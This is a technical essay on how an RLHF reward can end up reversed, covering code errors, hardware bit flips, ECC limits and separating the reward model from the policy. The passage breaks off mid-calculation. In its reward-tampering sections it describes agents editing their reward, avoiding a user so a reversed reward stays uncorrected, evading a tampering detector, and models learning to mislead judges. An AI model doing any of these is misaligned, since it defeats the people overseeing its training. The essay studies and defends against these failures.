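A sign error can make the reward rise during training while the answers get worse, but so can other bugs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human judges without making them right more often. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on its code and found faults, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*.

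In the main task, the policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could process 4,096. Fluri and his colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it rated about 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the answers and the argument, not the story. In the rerun of the original setup, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

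They then supplied the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

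They reran only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human judges. The original researchers replied that the limits were intentional, since real judges often cannot check a long document. That is true of some human supervision, but the paper did not mention these limits, which change what its result means.

An anchor test can distinguish a reversed reward model from one that lacks the information it needs. The reversed model gets about 30% of the pairs right, while the other gets about half. Their results seldom overlap with 100 pairs but often do with 25. The test must give the reward model text in exactly the form it receives in training, including any cuts, or it will pass a model that works only on complete texts.

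### A rising score does not prove the sign is right

The opposite mistake is to take improvement as proof that the reward is correct. The evidence for this comes from checkable rewards in mathematics, not from human feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with several reward schemes. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before training (49.4%) and after.

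| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer scheme used problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the coin-flip and wrong-answer schemes. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

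In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so outputs that are already common can gain more. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing code, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

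Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH-500 but attributed them to memorization. Given the first 60% of a problem, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not. When they reversed the reward, using 1 minus the correct value, performance collapsed rapidly.

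Some of the supposedly wrong answers in the original experiment were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the answers and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly for this reason. A model trained on the remaining data scored 9 points below one trained on correct answers and about the same as one rewarded only for using the box. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but did worse when each had several.

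Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards also produced gains in Llama and QwQ models, and they argue that neither clipping nor memorisation fully explains them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

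*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a simple theory of random checking errors. J is 1 minus the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, minus the share of right answers that it rejects. The theory predicts that the model will learn if J is positive, drift aimlessly if it is zero and collapse if it is negative. A completely reversed checker accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J is −1 and the theory predicts collapse. In one experiment the survey cites, a Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 76% with none flipped, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped.

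A trial run therefore needs a control. The developer can run it twice from the same starting point, once as intended and once with the reward multiplied by −1, and delete the second copy afterwards. If both copies improve by similar amounts, the test is measuring something other than the sign, such as learning to use the required format. Anchor pairs need a similar precaution, because clipping can favour outputs the policy already tends to write. In about half the pairs, the policy should initially be more likely to write the worse output, so that it cannot pass merely by becoming more confident.

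## Error-correcting memory and the hardware faults it misses

In a 2020 online discussion about AI systems that might pursue the opposite of their goal, one participant suggested error-correcting memory (ECC) as a safeguard. ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data, which the hardware uses to detect or repair small numbers of bit flips. Another participant replied that ECC could stop a bit flip in a stored goal, but that a reversal in the direction of the reward model's updates seemed harder to prevent.

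Error-correcting code (ECC) memory doesn't prevent most reversed updates, because it checks only that the value read from memory is the one that was written. If someone swaps the labels or drops a minus sign, the program stores a wrong value and ECC preserves it. A single bit flip in the wrong place can also reverse every later update, and ECC doesn't catch every bit flip.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

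Developers often train language models in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. One bit, s, holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent, e, and seven hold a fraction, m. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a paper on protecting AI models from memory errors, give the value as

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m).

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 (01111110 in binary) and m = 0. Each row below shows the result of flipping one bit of 0.5.

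| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

Only a flip in the sign bit turns a number into its negative. A flip in the fraction changes the number by at most half its size, and a flip in the exponent multiplies or divides it by anything from 2 to 2^128. Ko and colleagues treat the exponent bits as the most dangerous, which is correct for a model's general accuracy. But a simple range check would catch a reward of 10^38 and stop the run, while a reward flipped from 0.5 to −0.5 would pass any check on size.

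Compressed models often store weights as 8-bit integers and multiply each group by a shared scale factor. In the usual encoding, the first bit of the integer counts for −128, so flipping it turns 5 into −123, not −5. But flipping the sign bit of the scale factor negates every weight in the group.

### Which bits could reverse a reward model

The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 of 2019 turns a text into 1,280 numbers, h_1 to h_1280. A linear final layer, or score head, multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results:

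r = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_1280·h_1280 + b.

Negating all the weights reverses every ranking, whatever the constant b is, but a hardware fault could negate them all only by flipping all 1,280 sign bits. If each bit independently had a 1 in 10 chance of flipping, the chance of all of them flipping would be 10^−1280.

Flipping k randomly chosen signs multiplies the score gap between two outputs by 1 − 2k/1280 on average. One flip therefore shrinks the average gap by 0.16%, and the ranking tends to reverse only after more than 640 flips. The effect of a flip varies widely between weights, though, because some weights multiply much larger numbers than others.

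An experiment on a different small model shows how large the differences can be. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits in the stored weights of OPT-125M, a language model they had compressed to 8-bit integers. The model has about 85 million weights of the kind they exposed, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity is better.

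Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen then replayed individual bit flips from failed trials and found some that could cause the collapse on their own. In the cases they traced, the affected weights all multiplied the same internal number, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a reward model's score head has a similarly outsized input, flipping the sign of one weight could reverse the ranking of many pairs that differ mainly in that input.

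Even the worst of these failures broke the model without reversing it. A model that guessed at random among OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000, and a model trained to avoid the right token would have a higher one. Ko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights take up about 128 billion bits. When they flipped one bit per billion in its weights and intermediate values, its score on a four-choice test fell to the level of guessing in every trial, whereas a reversed model would have scored well below 25%.

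A complete reversal from one flip requires a value that acts on every score or every update at once. Several such values exist:

- The gain that normalises the reward model's scores. With the gain of 0.5 and the bias of −1.5 from the earlier example, raw scores of 7 and 3 become 2 and 0. If the gain's sign bit flips, they become −5 and −3. Unlike the earlier error, which also negated the bias, this one would show up in a check on the mean, which moves from 0 to −3.
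- The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A negative learning rate has the same effect as a reversed optimiser.
- The scale factor of a compressed score head. Liu and Chen excluded scale factors from their experiment. In their scheme each output of a layer has one scale factor, and a score head has only one output. If a developer compressed the score head this way, all 1,280 weights would share a single sign bit.
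- True-or-false settings, such as the optimiser's "maximize" option or a flag that records which output "1" refers to. Many programs store these as a 0 or a 1, which differ in one bit.

Accidental flips are very unlikely to hit one of these bits. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training, may have 80 gigabytes of memory, or 640 billion bits. If 16,384 such GPUs each had 1,000 random flips a month and nothing corrected them, a particular bit would flip on one of them about once every 3,300 years. With a hundred equally critical bits, one would flip about once every 33 years. These figures assume that flips land at random, which isn't true when a worn-out chip fails repeatedly in one place or an attacker chooses the target.

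Developers should find and remove these single points of failure, since the fixes need almost no extra resources. A program can store the natural logarithm of the gain instead of the gain itself, which keeps the gain positive because e raised to any real power is positive. For example, a gain of 0.5 is stored as −0.69, and flipping that sign changes the gain to 2, which stretches the scores but keeps them in the right order. If a program needs a switch, it can store the direction as one of two 32-bit codes and stop if it reads anything else. The two codes should differ in every bit, so that turning one into the other takes 32 flips. A program can also keep three copies of a value and use the majority value, but this fails if it made all three from an original that was already wrong.

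### How the check bits work

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the basic method in 1950. Suppose the data are the four bits 1011. Hamming's code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
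- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 6 flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the hardware reads the word back, it counts the 1s in each group again. After the flip at position 6, the count is still even in group 1 but odd in groups 2 and 4. Adding the numbers of the two failed groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, and the hardware flips that bit back. This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups.

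This code cannot correct two flips. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 fail and the hardware flips position 5, which was correct. The data now read 0101, with three of the four bits wrong.

Adding an eighth bit, set so that the whole word has an even number of 1s, prevents this mistake. A single flip makes the total odd, so the hardware repairs it as before. Two flips leave the total even but make some group checks fail, so the hardware reports an uncorrectable error instead of attempting a repair. Engineers call this kind of code single-error correction, double-error detection.

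Three flips can still get past the check. If positions 3, 5 and 6 flip, every group still has an even number of 1s and only the total is odd. The hardware treats this as a flip of the eighth bit alone and returns 0101 as sound data.

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. A code of this type uses 8 check bits for 64 bits of data and 10 for 256. According to Ko and colleagues, current GPU memory has room for 16 check bits per 256 bits of data, which is six more than this code needs but far too few to repair large faults.

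### How often graphics memory fails

Estimates of how often GPU memory fails vary greatly, mainly because some count every error and others count only the errors that ECC could not repair. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted only unrepaired errors. Their logs cover January 2022 to May 2024 on Delta, a University of Illinois computing system with 1,168 GPUs. Delta's GPUs correct single-bit errors automatically and don't log them, so the study includes only memory errors with at least two flipped bits. By this count, the average time between errors was over 30 times longer for the memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware.

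When Delta's GPUs detect an uncorrectable error, they replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. The A100 and H100 models can also shut down any program using the bad address. Cui and colleagues found that the newer recovery features limited the effect on running programs in 70.6% of cases. In one case, containment failed, and the error continued for 17 days during a testing period because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset the GPU.

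Ko and colleagues collected figures that include errors before correction. In a Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators, an older type of stacked memory called HBM2 averaged 35 errors per device per month, compared with 0.07 for ordinary server memory at ByteDance. The systems and workloads differed, so the ratio of about 500 is only a rough guide. Newer stacked memory repairs many errors inside the memory chip.

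Error-correcting memory can't correct every error. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs and attributed 72 interruptions over a 54-day period to uncorrectable memory errors. That is one every 18 hours across the cluster, or about one per GPU every 34 years. For preventing reversals, an interruption is a good result, because the hardware detected the error and the run stopped. Errors that the hardware repairs wrongly or never detects matter more, and they can't be counted from an error log.

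### What gets past the check bits

Faults in neighbouring bits often have a common cause. Ko and colleagues describe a circuit in stacked memory that serves 32 data bits at once. If it fails, it can corrupt all 32, far more than one-error correction can handle. Their system, RangeGuard, divides the possible values into ranges and, for each value, uses the check bits to protect only the range it falls in. If a fault moves a value out of its range, the system replaces it with a typical value from the original range. With 16 check bits, it tolerates two such errors, which may affect up to 64 data bits. A system of this kind catches a sign flip only if x and −x fall into different ranges, and a designer might well put small values around zero in the same range.

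An attacker can also flip bits deliberately by accessing memory in a way that disturbs neighbouring cells. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) notes that published attacks of this kind have bypassed ECC and that others have flipped bits in GPU memory, but it describes them as slow and laborious. The calculation of once in 3,300 years does not apply to deliberate attacks, since an attacker needs to hit only one well-chosen bit.

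Tahmasivand and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on ECC. Their program runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the numbers in its last layer with a stored copy. It detected over 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips, and increased the running time by about 1% to 7.7%. They designed it for finished models, whose weights should never change.

A reward model's weights are frozen while the policy trains against it, so a developer can score the same few outputs at regular intervals and require exactly the same scores each time, provided the calculation is set up to be repeatable. This is a stricter test than checking whether the better output in each anchor pair still scores higher, because a damaged weight that leaves the anchor rankings intact will usually still change the scores slightly. The comparison detects only changes, so a reward model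 that training had already reversed when the developer recorded the reference scores will keep passing.

Processors can also make mistakes while calculating, outside the memory that ECC protects. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, regard such errors as harder to deal with than memory errors. One defence uses checksums for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time. Suppose a layer has the weights

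W = (1 2; 3 4)

and the input is (5, 6). The correct output is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The program can get the same total by first adding up the columns of W, which gives (4, 6), and then calculating 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a faulty processor returns (17, −39), the total is −22 and the program knows that something went wrong.

This check detects a sign error in the multiplication but not one in W itself. If every weight in W has the wrong sign, both totals are −56 and the check passes. ECC has the same limitation. If a processor wrongly calculates a gain of −0.5, the memory hardware generates correct check bits for −0.5 and protects that value from then on.

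### Silent data corruption in training runs

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without signaling an error. Meta attributed six interruptions of the same 54-day Llama 3 run to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Four recent studies examined how such faults affect language-model training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. The other three created artificial faults: *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) and *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

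| Study | Faults | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Natural faults in 15 machines, each compared with a healthy machine | Transformers trained from scratch; Mistral-7B for fine-tuning |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications | Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Permanent and intermittent faults, based on simulations of the H100's circuits | GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters, 7,664 runs |
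| Xia and colleagues | Brief faults that flip four bits in each affected activation or gradient | Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B |

Most faults did little visible harm. Depending on the number format, 57–76% of the runs by Tyagi and colleagues ended with a perplexity within 1% of the normal value. The harm depended heavily on how often faults occurred. In tests on the 60-million-parameter model, Altenbernd and colleagues measured a loss of 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step out of 1,000. The loss rose to 4.77 with a fault in one step out of ten, and to 7.38 with a fault in every step.

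Hardware faults can damage a model even when its loss looks normal. Ma and colleagues found that the loss on faulty machines stayed almost identical to that on healthy ones while the weights steadily diverged. Tyagi and colleagues saw the same divergence, and some models with near-normal perplexity did worse on reading and reasoning tests. A standard safeguard, which skips any training step whose loss isn't a valid number, rescued many of their runs but could not detect faults that produced wrong but valid numbers. Xia and colleagues found that the faults with the most lasting effects were often hard to see when they occurred. Errors in the part of the model that computes how much weight each token gives the others changed the loss only slightly at first, but caused the largest increases by the end of training.

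None of the four studies reported a training run that pursued the opposite of its objective. Measurements by Ma and colleagues help explain why. The team compared the gradient, the list of slopes that determines how each weight changes, on faulty and healthy machines. In the worst case, the difference was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, which can turn the gradient by less than 3 degrees. A complete reversal would change the gradient from g to −g, a difference of 200%. Some individual values inside the model were wrong by enormous factors, but they were too rare to change the overall direction much.

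Sign flips had little effect. When Altenbernd and colleagues tested every bit position in turn, only flips in exponent bits made a measurable difference. This fits the calculation for the score head, since each fault affected one number among many in a large multiplication. They did not test flips in a gain or a learning rate, so their results don't show what those would do.

Splitting training across many GPUs also provides some protection, because each GPU calculates a gradient from its own share of the data and the system averages the results. Tyagi and colleagues used 16 GPUs and noted that the averaging dilutes errors in the gradients for the weights. If one of 16 GPUs sent a fully reversed gradient and the others sent the same correct one, the average would be (15 − 1)/16, or 87.5% of the correct gradient, still in the right direction. The update would reverse only if more than half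 of the GPUs sent reversed gradients. Averaging doesn't protect against a sign error in the code, which affects every GPU.

On one of the faulty machines, fine-tuning on a multiple-choice task reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 56% to zero. Ma and colleagues traced the failure to a sudden jump in the loss near the end of training, which corrupted the weights. Models fine-tuned on the same machine for other tasks did about as well as usual. Guessing would have got some answers right, so the zero could mean that Mistral-7B had learned to choose wrong answers, as in a reversal, but it is more likely that the model no longer gave recognisable answers.

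The main remedy is to recompute suspicious training steps. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the weight updates and repeat a step if it suddenly jumps. After 10,000 steps, repeated faults had raised the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 3.26 to 3.34. Recomputing steps brought the loss back to 3.26, and the monitoring slowed training by about 1%. Xia and colleagues tested this method on their own models and measured a slowdown of 11–12%, with less complete protection. Their own system slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen. It kept training close to normal even with faults dense enough to make unprotected runs diverge.

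That system calculates the attention inputs twice and compares the results. It also multiplies the loss by 2^15 before calculating the gradients, then divides them by the same number. Small gradients have many zeros among their exponent bits, and a flip from 0 to 1 makes them vastly larger. Scaling them up turns more of those bits into 1s, so a flip is more likely to shrink the gradient. The scaling doesn't protect against a flipped sign bit, because the gradient is still negated after the division.

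Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on their faulty machines and found them unreliable. They think recalculation may be the best way to detect silent corruption, and they suggest having an additional machine repeat the work of a different training machine at each step.

Monitoring update size and repeating calculations are poorly suited to detecting a reversal. An update and its negative have the same size, so a sign error that is present from the start causes no jump in the monitored value. Repeating a calculation reveals a fault only if the second result differs from the first, as it usually does after an occasional hardware error. A dropped minus sign in the code gives the same wrong result on every machine, and so does a flipped bit in a stored setting that both attempts read.

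None of the four studies trained a reward model or used RLHF. Much of what they found should still apply, since reward models train with the same matrix multiplications. But the studies injected faults into large arrays of numbers, where one wrong sign has little effect. The single values that could reverse a whole run remain untested. A small experiment could test them by flipping the sign bit of the gain, the learning rate or a scale factor during a short RLHF run and recording which existing checks detect the fault.

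## Keeping the reward model separate from the model it trains

System separation means keeping the reward model in different weights, processes, machines or hands from the policy. It stops a fault on one side from spreading to the other, and it can prevent the policy from changing its own reward. However, it removes none of the eight places where a sign can flip. (Design separation, despite the similar name, is the different idea of building a system so that a reversal does less harm.)

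### Four degrees of separation

The lowest degree of separation is to give the reward model and the policy separate weights, as OpenAI's 2019 system did. Updating the policy then leaves the reward model unchanged, so if a temporary fault reverses one policy update, the scores stay correct and later updates move the policy back in the right direction. The developer can also test the reward model on anchor pairs and freeze it before training the policy.

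A reward model with its own weights can still depend on the policy if it reads the policy's internal numbers instead of its text. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows how this could reverse a reward. A model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), then, after further training, represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function that reads those numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A reward model that reads only text avoids this.

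The reward model can run in its own process, which is a running program with memory that the operating system protects from other programs. A bug in the policy's training program then can't overwrite the reward model's weights or settings. The reward model can also keep running a tested version of its code while programmers refactor everything else. Separation would probably not have prevented the 2019 error, because the extra minus sign was most likely applied to the whole reward R, which the policy's training program computes after it receives the reward model's score.

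Running the reward model on a separate machine also confines hardware faults. A faulty processor in the policy's machine can't miscalculate a score on the other machine, though it can still corrupt the score after it arrives. Separation also makes it harder for a policy that runs programs during training to edit the reward model, because a policy that can edit files on its own machine would still have to break into the second one.

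The highest degree of separation gives different people authority over the reward model and the policy. Someone who can change only the policy's code can't swap the labels or alter the reward model to hide a fault, and the team that owns the reward model can test its scores without relying on the policy team. But a person with full control of the policy's code can still put a minus sign in front of a correct score. Preventing that requires approval rules within each team.

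### Systems with no separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to freeze or move to another machine. In place of a reward model's score, it uses β log(π/ρ), where π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to an output. This quantity changes with every update to the policy. A developer can compare it on the two outputs of an anchor pair, but only after training has begun, because the policy starts out equal to the reference model and the quantity is then zero for every output. A developer who trains a separate reward model can discover swapped labels before they affect the policy, but in DPO the labels affect the policy from the first step.

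A self-judging model scores its own answers. If a faulty update makes it favor worse answers, the same update may also change the scores that guide the next update, so the error can reinforce itself. A frozen reward model would keep giving the correct scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a related failure that occurred without a reversed reward. A model trained on its own evaluations first improved at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then got worse while its reward kept rising. With several models as evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the evaluators.

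### Where training frameworks run the reward model

Current frameworks separate text generation from training more clearly than they separate the reward model from the policy. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that synchronous frameworks such as verl usually generate text and train on the same machines, while asynchronous ones usually give each task its own machines and send the updated policy weights across the network. In the paper's workflow, a learned reward model runs during the training phase, along with the reference model and the network that predicts the reward. The reward model therefore has separate weights but doesn't necessarily run on its own machine.

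Their system, RobustRL, isolates failures so that a broken machine doesn't stop the whole run. It treats a training machine as failed if its GPUs do no matrix calculations for five minutes. If a text-generating machine produces nothing for 60 seconds, RobustRL checks whether the machine still responds. A reversed run would pass these tests, because it keeps the GPUs as busy as a correct one. Chen and colleagues leave errors in code and configuration to an older method that restarts the whole task. If nobody has corrected the code, the restarted run will have the same wrong sign.

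### Policies that change their own reward

Reward tampering occurs when a system influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, or with the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the function's inputs. A self-driving car would be tampering with the inputs if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

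Their main example involves a sign. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want θ_diamond to be +1 and θ_rock to be −1, but the program starts with a reward for rocks instead. The agent can flip the sign of either parameter by standing on a particular tile. If it visits the user, the program sets both parameters to their intended values. An agent that maximises its total reward sets both to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

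One proposed remedy makes the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from switching to one that gives higher rewards. This protects a correct reward function from accidental changes, but Everitt and colleagues show that it can also keep a reversed one from being corrected. If the agent takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If its planning ignores this effect, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

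In ordinary RLHF, the policy only writes text and cannot access the reward model's files, but a policy that can run programs might be able to. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which language models edited the files that defined their reward, although those files played no part in their actual training. This is evidence that models can alter a grader they can reach, but not that any model has reversed its own training. A policy that earns negative scores could gain from flipping the sign of its reward, which would make those scores positive.

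Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against more capable systems. They prefer designs in which tampering brings no advantage.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such design. At each step, the agent draws two actions from its policy independently. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

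Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the system records at that step. In standard training, the agent receives 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the recorded rating for working is one point higher than the rating for tampering, whether the agent has just tampered (11 versus 10) or not (1 versus 0).

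The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the true rating, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) the change in the weights that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the last factor is always zero and tampering has no effect on the average update. Separating E[c] from the rest is valid only because the agent drew a and k independently.

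Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, feedback stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
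| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the second row learned to move the blocks a little at a time and evaded the detector in 46% of episodes. In the last row, an agent with no incentive to tamper still bumped into the blocks occasionally. Training on approval of individual actions, even without decoupling, produced much of the improvement. The results average only two runs per method, and a trained network supplied the ratings instead of a human supervisor.

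The proof covers only tampering that adds the same amount to every rating. Negation lowers a rating of 3 by 6 points but a rating of 1 by only 2, so the proof doesn't cover it. If a code error negates every rating, decoupled approval learns the opposite of what people want, as any other method would.

The outcome is less obvious if ratings are negated only when the agent tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the average recorded rating of k is

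(1 − p) · δ(k) − p · δ(k) = (1 − 2p) · δ(k).

The average has the right sign as long as p is below one half, so training makes tampering rarer if the supervisor rates it below the alternatives. When p is above one half, the sign is wrong and training makes tampering more common. Decoupled approval therefore offers some protection when an agent has only begun to explore tampering, but none once the agent usually tampers.

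### Errors at the interface and in shared labels

Separation creates a new opportunity for sign errors, because two teams must agree on whether a higher number means better or worse. If both teams notice a mismatch and each adds a minus sign on its own side, the minus signs cancel and the policy is still trained toward worse outputs.

The teams can reduce this risk by naming the quantity and its direction in every message. They can also include an anchor pair in every batch that the policy's program sends for scoring. The program would use the returned scores only if the better anchor output scored higher. This tests the connection with each batch and requires scoring only two extra outputs. The check doesn't cover later steps, so the program can still negate a score after it passes.

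Separation also fails if both sides rely on the same reversed labels. Suppose one team trains the reward model on a file with swapped preference labels, and another team trains a larger model on the same file to evaluate the finished policy. The larger model will give the reversed policy high scores, even if other people control that model and run it on other machines.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found a milder form of this problem with correctly labeled data. The study trained policies with reward models, then judged the results with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2. PaLM 2 is a general language model that had never seen those data and was given a written instruction to pick the better response. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further training had made the policy worse. A judge of this kind is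 also useful for checking whether the reward is reversed, because which response it prefers depends on the word "better" in the instruction rather than on a column in the label file.

### When the policy shapes the comparisons

In RLHF, people usually compare outputs that the policy generated. The policy can therefore influence the reward model through the labels, even if it has no access to the machine that runs the reward model. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering.

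Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was trained to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 stood in for human labelers and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. In a survey of human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

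The reward model learned to favour the word "AI" itself. When Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. In a similar test, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time. Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of the policy's answers that contained "AI" from 19% to 100%. In further experiments that picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the same mechanism amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favour of the model's survival.

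This doesn't count as a reversal, because the labels favored the answers that contained the word. But on pairs that differ only in that word, the reward model's rankings differ from those of the judge that labeled its data, as they would after a partial reversal. Anchor pairs that compare a good answer with a bad one wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would need to know which feature to suspect and test pairs that differ only in that feature.

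Separating the reward model from the policy didn't prevent the effect. Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models that had never been trained on the policy's outputs and that gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. When the researchers used these models to select the best of several answers, the word still became more common, because the policy's good answers contained it. The increase disappeared only when the researchers made answers with and without the word about equally good.

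They deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. But a small share of biased pairs may be enough for amplification. When only 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset had the biased pattern, the amplification was about as strong as with the original data.

### Several reward models voting

A developer can train several reward models and take a majority vote, so that the correct models outvote a reversed one. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail independently.

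Suppose each of three models has a probability of 0.001 of being reversed. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two models are reversed is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures come from a cause that reverses all three at once, such as a swapped label file. The shared cause has a probability of 0.0001, and each model also has a probability of 0.0009 of failing on its own. The chance of a wrong majority is then about

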